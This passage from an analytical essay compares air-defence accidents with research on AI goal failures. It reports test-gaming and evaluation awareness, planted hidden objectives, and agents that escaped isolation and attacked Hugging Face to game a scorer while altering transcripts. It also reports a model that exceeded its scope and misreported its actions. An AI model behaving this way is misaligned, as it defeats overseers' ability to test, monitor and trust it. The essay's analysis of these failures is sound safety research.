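A stress test makes conditions harsher than normal, with more tracks, more interference or longer running times, so that weaknesses appear sooner. The method works only if failures under exaggerated conditions are related to failures in ordinary use, and if the testers choose the right conditions to exaggerate. Leaving a Patriot battery running for several days would have exposed the clock error behind the failure at Dhahran, while testing a freshly started computer against twice as many missiles would not.

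Simulation makes it practical to run many tests. If a crew spent ten minutes on each simulated sortie, one at a time, 61,500 sorties would take 10,250 hours, or about 14 months without a break. Showing the crew many aircraft at once would shorten this, and software running without a crew could be much faster. But a simulator can reveal a failure only if it includes the cause. Patriot's simulators apparently did not model IFF adequately, so a million runs could have missed the Tornado's problem. A simulator also cannot produce false tracks from interference unless its programmers already know that interference can cause them.

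Formal proof doesn't rely on trials, so it can rule out errors too rare for any test to find. Engineers write the specification as mathematical statements and prove that the program satisfies them for every permitted input. The proof assumes that the specification is right and that the mathematical model matches the real machine. Engineers who tried to prove that Patriot's range gate stays accurate however long the system runs would have failed and found the clock error. If they had assumed that the system would run for only the few hours its designers planned for, the proof could have succeeded despite the error.

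Butler and Finelli accept that testing cannot show whether formal proof or voting between versions is better for the most demanding systems, so engineers have to choose on other grounds. For a weapon, it makes sense to combine the methods by proving the simple parts, simulating heavy traffic, and using scarce test flights to check the simulator and try the conditions that worry people most.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

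The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of care could remove this kind of risk. In his theory of "normal accidents", some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Accidents in such systems may be rare, but they are inevitable over a long enough period.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the think tank CNAS, retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. This all happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours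 and 20 minutes to discover that the pressure valve was open. Engineers could have prevented each fault, but nobody had predicted the combination.

If Perrow is right, the rule of three is of limited use. Testers can measure the failure rate of each part, but they can't multiply those rates to predict an accident caused by interactions they don't know about. CNAS also concludes that designers often cannot accurately predict how often such accidents will happen.

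The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's description well, because the standby procedure, itself a safeguard, interacted with automatic mode in a way the officer in charge did not expect. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should make decisions, since a tightly coupled system needs central control so that people can act quickly, while a complex one needs people on the spot to use their judgement. That night the order came from the command post, and only Alpha had time to use its judgement.

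Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some groups, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine and aircraft carrier crews, run dangerous and complex systems for years with very few accidents. These organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank, learn from small failures, and shift authority between the centre and the people on the spot as needed. CSET compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed. It also warns that accidents remain possible when people are under stress. The Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, fired at its own side's jets after weeks of small failures that its crew could have learned from.

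The two theories conflict less than they appear to. If each sortie carries any chance of an accident, an accident becomes almost certain given enough sorties. In that sense Perrow's claim is true but not very informative. The practical question is how low an organisation can push the rate. A war like that of 2003 has an 86 per cent chance of at least one loss if the rate is 1 in 20,500 per sortie, but only a 2 per cent chance if it is 1 in 2 million. The evidence for high-reliability organisations suggests that such improvements are possible, but it comes largely from organisations with experienced, stable crews. According to Hawley, Patriot operators changed jobs too often to become proficient.

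*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, argues that both theories start too late because they look at how an organisation runs a system it already has, while designers and contractors make most of the decisions that affect safety years earlier. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90 per cent of such decisions at the concept stage. Hawley, who made a similar complaint about late testing, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

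The article correctly argues that the Dhahran accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because engineers understood the clock error and had a correction. But its claim that a better Army culture or structure could not have prevented the deaths is unconvincing. The Huntsville office that received the Israeli warning was part of the Army, and high-reliability researchers recommend learning from such warnings.

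### What the calculations assume

The rule of three and the calculations that follow it all assume that trials resemble real use. At Dhahran, the chance of missing a Scud depended on how long the computer had been running. Ten thousand successful trials of a battery restarted every morning would have put the upper limit on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000, but the same battery would still have missed the Scud after running for 100 hours. Butler and Finelli warn that when the chance of failure changes with time, testers must measure it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. *Machine Failing* cites the historian Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defence systems need very different software settings in field tests and in real use, so a trial may not test the configuration used in combat.

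Tests also have to resemble war in how failures cluster. CNAS points out that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, while identical machines can. If every battery runs the same software, one unusual condition could produce many wrong engagements on the same day. An average of one loss in 20,500 sorties might then reflect many wars without such losses and one week with a disastrous number of them.

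The calculations also assume that the system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. This is fairly safe to assume for Patriot's software, provided the settings match, but less so for the crews, who are probably more alert in a trial. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes Patriot and Aegis as older systems that follow fixed rules, so engineers can in principle trace why an input led to an output. It contrasts them with machine-learning systems, which are trained rather than programmed and don't behave in reliably predictable ways outside the conditions of their training. If such a system can also recognise a test and act differently in it, even 61,500 clean trials would establish no upper limit on how often it fails in use.

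## Whether any of these accidents was a goal failure

None of these accidents was a goal failure, because nothing in the record shows Patriot, Aegis or the Tor pursuing an objective its makers did not intend. The closest case is Patriot, whose broad criteria for identifying missiles led working equipment to single out the wrong aircraft. The accidents may still bear on whether testing could reveal a goal failure, but they are weaker evidence on that question than they first appear.

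### Applying the definitions

Two questions sort most of the failures in the machines.

| Accident | Did the system follow its specification? | Did the specification match what its makers wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, on the Navy's evidence | Not for displays and an IFF gate in crowded airspace |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Yes, the program ran as written | Only for runs of a few hours |
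| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot did, but the aircraft's IFF did not | No, the missile criteria were too broad |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear for the false track, yes for the launch | Not under the improvised standby procedure |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Apparently | Nobody has shown otherwise |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Link 16 did not; unclear for IFF | Unclear for how IFF worked with other systems |

A goal failure also requires an objective that steers the system's behaviour across situations. One sign of such an objective is that the system finds another way to reach a result when the first is blocked. Aegis and the Tor showed no such behaviour. They displayed tracks and fired when people told them to, and the Patriot at Dhahran did not fire.

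The Patriot batteries of 2003 did more by themselves, but the RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile once the jet's flight path changed. That would have removed the reason to fire, whereas a system whose objective was to destroy aircraft would have kept targeting the jet after it levelled out.

The PAC-3 missiles that hit Lieutenant White's F/A-18 behaved more like machines with an objective. They searched with their own radar and kept homing on White as he tried to evade them. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, that the jet was answering IFF and that Patriot's radar showed it as an aircraft. The ground equipment had therefore identified it correctly, but the missiles still hit it. Patriot's makers intended the missiles to home in on what their seekers found, however, and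 for a few seconds they pursued that objective against the wrong object. If Postol is right that they should not have searched so widely, they malfunctioned, but that is still not a goal failure.

### Why a broad rule is not an objective

Engineers could have fixed Patriot's missile criteria by tightening them until a descending Tornado no longer met them, because nothing else in the software favoured shooting the jet down. The hypothetical program that learned to shoot down everything near an airfield would be harder to correct. If engineers forbade it to fire at anything labelled friendly, it would still have its objective, and it might wait for the label to lapse or fire at a target so close to the friendly aircraft that both were destroyed.

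Engineers can also read a written rule, so the RAF board could explain what was wrong with Patriot's criteria without running a trial. But a learned objective results from numerical settings that training has adjusted, and engineers cannot simply read it off those settings.

But learning alone does not give a system an objective. CNAS describes a study of neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of examples, that could identify objects in pictures about as well as people. The networks also identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. They had learned rules that were too broad, the same fault as Patriot's, but their rules are harder to inspect. These networks only sort pictures and do not act to bring about a result. Patriot's failure therefore differs from a goal failure in two ways, because its rules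 were written rather than learned, and because they sorted tracks rather than setting an objective.

### Scharre's use of the Patriot case

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, wrote the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The report defines a failure as any behaviour that departs from what the operator intended. Patriot failed twice in 2003 under this definition, which covers malfunctions, bad specifications and wrong goals.

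In the book, however, Scharre writes that Patriot "did not fail, per se", because nothing broke and the system shot down what people had authorised it to. The two statements are compatible if "did not fail" means that Patriot did not malfunction. That fairly describes Patriot's part in the Tornado shootdown, but it is harder to defend for the F/A-18, where by his own account the radar showed a missile that did not exist.

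His main concern in the CNAS report is "damage potential", the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. He imagines a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could watch or stop. He thinks the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was so rare that it probably would not have recurred, but the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could have, and such a Patriot might then have shot down many more friendly aircraft. He cites the F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to the day after the Tornado was lost, and a news report that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The training incidents are better evidence, because a radar can lock on to an aircraft without the system having misidentified it.

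This distinction between repeatable errors and coincidences is the most useful part of his analysis for thinking about goal failures. A wrong objective would cause repeatable errors, and every copy of the same software would share it. CNAS recommends keeping a person in the chain to stop a repeatable error after the first mistake, which works if the person finds out it was a mistake.

Scharre repeats the Army investigators' criticism that Patriot units trusted the system "without question", but in his account of the Tornado shootdown, the officer in charge did question the system's identification of the plane as a missile. She was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training, and she radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but this told her very little because their radars may not have been in a position to see it.

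Scharre compares Patriot with learning systems on the basis of their opacity. He argues in the CNAS report that complicated rule-based software and neural networks can both surprise their users, and even their designers. He does not claim that Patriot had an objective of its own. In a footnote, he treats artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to handle new situations as people do, as a separate problem that might bring "more serious challenges".

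The closest thing to a goal failure in Scharre's discussion is his retelling of Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cistern with water. The broom keeps going after the cistern overflows and ignores an order to stop, and when Mickey chops it up, the splinters carry on fetching water. Scharre blames faulty instructions, since Mickey never specified when to stop, and suggests that the broom should have needed approval for each trip. But the broom also keeps going despite Mickey's attempts to stop it, whereas the Patriot launchers that commanders put on standby stayed there until an officer ordered them back up.

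#### Other views of the comparison

Hawley thinks the developers of newer automated systems may not know the history of older ones or may consider it irrelevant, though he names nobody who has argued this. He says the older lessons still apply, especially those about people. He writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its rules require. This part of the comparison is sound, because a crew can be bored or overconfident whether engineers wrote the software or trained it.

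Bode and Watts, who studied 28 air-defence systems, also focus on people. They argue that decades of using these systems have made it seem normal to give operators a small and nearly impossible role, which sets a precedent for autonomous weapons. Brookings uses the Patriot case to introduce military AI but warns that newer systems may make new types of error, which limits how much anyone can predict from an old case.

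*Machine Failing* emphasises early design decisions. In a learning system, the nearest equivalent is choosing what to train it on and what to reward. Those choices influence the system's objective without specifying it, so reviewers would learn less from them than they could from Patriot's early design decisions.

Patriot followed fixed rules, so its accidents cannot show how a machine would behave if it had learned the wrong objective. This is not a reason to reject the comparison altogether, because the accidents still offer lessons about crews and about armies that ignore their own test results.

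### From crude failures to subtle ones

The accidents suggest a pessimistic argument about testing:

1. Testing missed failures in Patriot and Aegis that were crude and, once they happened, plain to see.
2. Goal failures are harder to see.
3. Testing will therefore miss goal failures too.

#### What testing missed

Scharre writes that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. This agrees with Hawley's recollection of incidents in earlier tests, though neither gives dates or numbers. If they are right, the Army knew of the general weakness before the war, even if nobody had tested the exact combination of a silent transponder and a descent towards the battery.

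People had also seen other faults in advance. The Israelis had measured the clock drift behind the failure at Dhahran, soldiers had reported false missile tracks before the invasion of Iraq, and the crew of the Gettysburg had lived with a faulty IFF for weeks. In each case the organisation did not act on the evidence in time. We can learn little from these failures about whether a test can detect a fault. They are still discouraging for anyone worried about goal failures, because a test that reveals a wrong objective is no use if the system goes into service anyway. But the remedy is to give somebody the authority to keep such a system out of service, rather than to improve the tests.

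A third possibility is that engineers find a fault and wrongly believe they have fixed it. Scharre recalls that a bug made the chess computer Deep Blue play a random move against Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had seen the bug in a test game that year and thought they had fixed it, but they had missed one case.

The F-22 fighter is a better example of a crude failure that testing missed. According to CNAS, which cites a retired general's remarks on CNN, the onboard computers of eight F-22s shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not shown how crossing it would affect the software.

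A list of accidents is also a biased sample of what testing achieves, because it leaves out the faults that testers caught. For example, it would omit the problems with launching several missiles at once that Patriot's 2002 trials revealed. The Army successfully completed the remaining test objectives in 2004. Judging how well testing works requires knowing how many faults it caught as well as how many it missed, and the public record does not include the number caught.

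#### Whether goal failures are harder to see

A goal failure is harder to recognise in a single trial, because the system looks competent. The airfield program would defend the field well in every simulated raid. But exposing a goal failure might take far fewer trials than exposing a rare coincidence, because a wrong objective affects every situation in which it conflicts with the intended one.

If 1 in 1,000 of the 41,000 sorties over Iraq flew with its IFF silent, the invented figure used earlier, then Patriot shot down one of 41 silent aircraft. A program that had learned to destroy every aircraft that did not reply would have attacked all 41. Testers would need about 3,000 sorties of ordinary flying for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this, compared with 123,000 for Patriot's fault. If they switched off the IFF deliberately, one approach would probably be enough, compared with about 120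 for Patriot's fault. The F-22's fault was just as easy to expose, because it would have appeared on a single flight across the date line.

This advantage depends on the trials including a situation where the two objectives conflict. If every aircraft near the airfield in testing is an enemy, a program that protects the field and one that shoots down everything will get the same score, however many raids the testers run. If the testers think to add a friendly transport, they can close this gap in test coverage.

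The advantage also disappears if the system recognises a trial and behaves as its makers want until the trial ends. Adding the friendly transport would then reveal nothing, because the system would let it pass. None of the 1988–2024 accidents involved anything like this.

"Harder to see" therefore covers very different failures. A wrong objective that the system does not hide could be easier to find than the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown, which experts still dispute. If the system hid the objective, the hiding could make it harder to find than anything in these cases. Patriot and Aegis never did this, so their record cannot show how often testing would miss a hidden objective.

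The argument also assumes that testers would have only the methods used on Patriot. They might have better ones, because they could copy the software and run it thousands of times in altered situations. But they would lose the ability to read the rules, which could have exposed Patriot's broad criteria without a test.

### What made the accidents discoverable

At first the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they had destroyed a missile. Scharre writes that the missile symbol disappeared from their screen and their shift ended. The mistake came to light because the other Tornado landed without ZG710. Patriot could not have alerted the crew to the mistake because, as CNAS points out, it had no sensors that could detect that it had hit a friendly aircraft.

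Wreckage and missing people revealed the other shootdowns too, and some goal failures would be equally obvious, such as the airfield program destroying a friendly transport. But suppose engineers reward a program for keeping the number of detected intruders low, and it learns to point its radar at empty sky. Its reports would look excellent, and no wreckage would reveal the failure, perhaps for years, until a real raid.

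Recorded data helped investigators explain the losses of the Tornado and Iran Air 655. They had much less data for the F/A-18 shootdown, which is still disputed. The makers of a learning system could record far more than anyone did in 2003, but a record of behaviour can fit more than one objective. We would expect a hundred successful defences of an airfield from a program that protects the field, and also from one that shoots down everything near it.

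Investigators also knew what the makers and users had intended, and could compare it with written rules. GAO compared the designers' assumption about running time with the program's arithmetic and found where the two didn't match. After a goal failure, investigators would probably know roughly what the makers had wanted, but they would have no written statement of the system's goal and would have to infer it from what the system did.

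Finally, nothing about these machines would make them behave differently under test. Anyone who ran the Dhahran program for 100 hours would get the same clock error. The same would be true of many goal failures. The airfield program, for example, shoots at whatever comes near, and it would do so whether or not an inspector was watching.

A system that fired in the accident would hold its fire in a reconstruction only if it had evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, and if behaving well in tests served its objective. Investigators might then conclude that the fault lay with the radar or the crew.

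## Experiments on finding wrong goals in AI systems

Experiments on finding wrong goals in AI have used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and programs that play simple video games. None has used a weapon in service, so the results apply to military systems only by analogy. But in most of these experiments the researchers know what is wrong with the system, so they can measure how often a test finds it, which no accident inquiry could do for Patriot.

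### The agent that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program, called an agent, to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The agent earned ten points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

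The agent became good at the game. But when the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles, apparently because it had learned to go right.

Ordinary test scores could not have shown this. A computer generates CoinRun's levels, so testers can try an agent on levels it has never seen. This is normally a good check that it has learned a skill and not just memorised a route. But if the coin is also at the right-hand end of the new levels, an agent that has learned to run right scores as well as one that has learned to get the coin. The invented airfield program had the same problem.

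A score can mislead even after testers move the coin because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. In a later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 of the usual levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, while a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

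Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was looking for the wall instead of heading right. The coin had always been next to a wall, so no number of ordinary levels could have distinguished the two. They made the end wall passable, and the agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got that far. By the rule of three, an agent that stopped at the wall more than about 3 per cent of the time would very probably have done so at least once in that many trials.

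The agent had two trained parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An engineer who examined only the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

#### How much variety is enough

In CoinRun, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

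In a less encouraging experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner instead. They then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. There is therefore no general figure for how much variety prevents a wrong goal, and engineers also have to guess which feature to vary.

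Sometimes the intended goal is unclear. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. That was wrong only if its makers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training had not settled which.

#### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that scores badly in new conditions may have the wrong goal, or it may simply have stopped coping. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by comparing two explanations of its moves, which they write as τ. One gives the probability of those moves if the agent is pursuing some reward, p_agt(τ), and the other their probability if it is following fixed responses with no goal, p_dev(τ). The agent has a wrong goal if its reward is low and, on average,

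p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They tried this in a small grid world. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that one agent, which reliably went to where its target used to be, was pursuing a goal. It gave 0.07 for another, which got stuck after starting from a new position. But the method needs a list of every goal the agent might have, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex settings. Nobody could write such a list for a language model, so researchers look for its goals in other ways.

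### Searching for a planted objective

In a hidden-objective audit, researchers train a model to have a secret objective or habit, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded it, even where the program's scoring was wrong, and to conceal this objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while a fourth team that could only exchange messages with the model did not.

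That suggests access matters, but only one team was restricted to messages, so it is hard to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. In another 2025 audit, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who saw only the models' replies could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed, which also suggests that access matters.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test repeatable by using an AI investigator. The researchers trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or praising everything that researchers at the AI company Anthropic show them. The four models combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

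The investigator, an Anthropic model, could chat with its target in all 13 set-ups and had another tool in 12 of them. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model in each set-up, for a total of more than 11,600 audits.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
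| Chat and a tool that shifts the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that supplies the first words of many replies | 51.6% |

#### Which access made the difference

The three best tools used only the model's output, but they needed more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives. They did no better than chat when the investigator had to write the inputs itself. They became useful when a second AI model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results together.

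Tools that read or altered the models' internal calculations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of the two kinds of concealment training. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. These results are consistent with those of Marks and colleagues, because none of the tools in *AuditBench* gave the investigator the target's training data. Much of what the successful teams gained from access in 2025 may have come from that data.

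How the researchers had trained a model affected the results at least as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent of audits of the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group is closest to the models that auditors will face in future. They also suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than those that emerge by themselves, because planted behaviours change a smaller part of the model.

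The investigator's success rate varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, it discovered an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. On one model from the easiest group, it discovered a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, auditors would need 47 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding the bias, and those attempts would produce 470 guesses, nearly all wrong. They would probably need more, because this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and copies of one investigator are likely to try the same things.

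#### What the success rates leave out

Every model in *AuditBench* had something planted in it, so the results don't include a false alarm rate, and an investigator that suspected everything would not be penalized. False alarms are a problem here because the models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and at least some of those 12 appear in the results, which may make the tools look more effective than they are.

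Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model, and that the damage changes what an audit finds.

Wang and colleagues took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models achieved 85.7 per cent of the original model's score for conversation, but only 46.7 per cent of its score for natural reasoning. The researchers then trained in the same rules by a different method, which restored much of the lost performance. The models that recovered most also became easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. In a second set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge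 and the tool's success was 0.76.

Damage of this kind would make an auditing tool look worse than it is. Other training methods leave obvious traces in a model's internals, which would make the tool look better than it is. The success rates in *AuditBench* could therefore be wrong in either direction. Wang and colleagues list *AuditBench* among the collections whose makers reported only how reliably the planted behaviour appeared, but Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, in an appendix, whether their models still followed instructions.

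### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

The planted models concealed their behaviour because researchers had trained them to. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Signs of this evaluation awareness go back to 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to check whether it was paying attention. A year later Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a newer Claude model reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of some test runs. Such remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

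In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

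Some of that success comes from the choice of transcripts. Chats made up 76 per cent of the tests but 56 per cent of the real use, where long coding sessions were more common, so a rule that labels every chat a test would score about 0.60. The models did much better than that, but style also affected their judgements. All of them tended to classify transcripts written by one Claude model as real use.

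Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They assume the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also don't measure whether a model would act differently after recognising a test.

Other experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert action before acting, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often reasoned that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert behaviour, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use.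 Li and colleagues cite three further studies in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and changed how models behaved on safety tests.

#### What a clean record is worth

A clean record is worthless if a model recognises every test and behaves well in it, but imperfect recognition leaves testers something to work with. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real tasks for tests, which would give an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose also that it misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes for real and never in the others. Testers would see misbehaviour in

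0.20 × 0.10 = 2 per cent

of tests, while users would see it in

0.80 × 0.10 = 8 per cent

of tasks. The tests would understate the problem by a factor of four, but they would reveal it after about 150 trials.

These figures are invented, and they assume that recognition varies independently from one test to the next. But tests from the same collection look alike. Li and colleagues found that three leading models assigned some collections an average probability above 0.83 of being tests. A model that recognises one such test may recognise them all, in which case running 150 near-copies would reveal no more than running one.

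### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

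OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

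METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

#### How good the evidence of motive is

METR had better records of motive than any inquiry into Patriot or the Vincennes. Fogarty had to rely mostly on what the cruiser's crew remembered saying, while METR had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents wrote as they worked. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision. METR also found that the agents under investigation had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. Three people could not read all the material, so they left much of the analysis to AI tools that METR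 calls "often-unreliable".

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account, though METR says none of the unexplained deletions were important to its conclusions. METR also admits that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of its editorial judgements, but it stands by its findings.

If METR is right about the motive, this comes much closer to a goal failure than anything Patriot or Aegis did. The agents were competent and persistent, and when they could not pass in the intended way, they looked for another way to get a passing score. But OpenAI had asked them to pass, and some had tasks they could not pass honestly. The case may therefore be partly a specification failure, like rewarding a program for every aircraft it destroys. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour,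 which would help settle the question. METR expects such a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

The agents knew that something was scoring them, and trying to satisfy the scorer led to the attack. Evaluation awareness can therefore cause bad behavior, as well as make models look better in tests than they are.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to improve isolation and monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. Another escape followed on 20 September, when an internal research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

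### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A week later, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 because of internal test results. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises the reasons. In alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intent, the model continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes misreported what it had done.

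*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the reports don't name the evaluations or give any rates. Outside readers therefore can't tell how large the difference was, or whether the model had identified the evaluations as tests.

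So testing can catch a model that exceeds its authority, and a company can act on the result. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was related to the one in the Hugging Face attack, but it was probably easier to find because it was common enough to show up in a comparison between two models. The Hugging Face attack, in July, came from hundreds of agents working together over several days, and METR found that they achieved things none could have managed alone. Testing one agent at a time would be unlikely to reveal this, and the Army's tests of single Patriot batteries had the same limit.

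The cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour is unknown, and the model may simply have become too persistent, so it is too early to call the behaviour a goal failure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that OpenAI will investigate what went wrong. Jain described the difficulty of balancing an agent's ability to push through obstacles with the need to stay within its limits.

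#### Two verdicts on the earlier model

Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, show how much results depend on the choice of tasks. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain. These attacks were also simulated, and Mint reports that they involved no real systems.

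Both findings could be right. A model might respect its limits better in everyday programming and worse in a task that involves hacking. Even if GPT-6 Astra had stayed in scope in all 54,000 tasks, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 in 18,000 only for tasks like those.

### Counterparts in weapons testing

Weapons testers already use, or could use, versions of several of these methods.

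| Method for AI systems | Counterpart for weapons |
|---|---|
| Moving the coin | Flying a friendly jet towards a battery with its IFF switched off |
| Planting an objective for auditors to find | Planting false labels for a crew to find |
| Comparing a model with its predecessor | Comparing an upgrade with the previous version, as in the Army's 1996 Patriot plan |
| Reading agents' messages and reasoning | Reading recorded radar tracks and button presses, as in the Vincennes inquiry |
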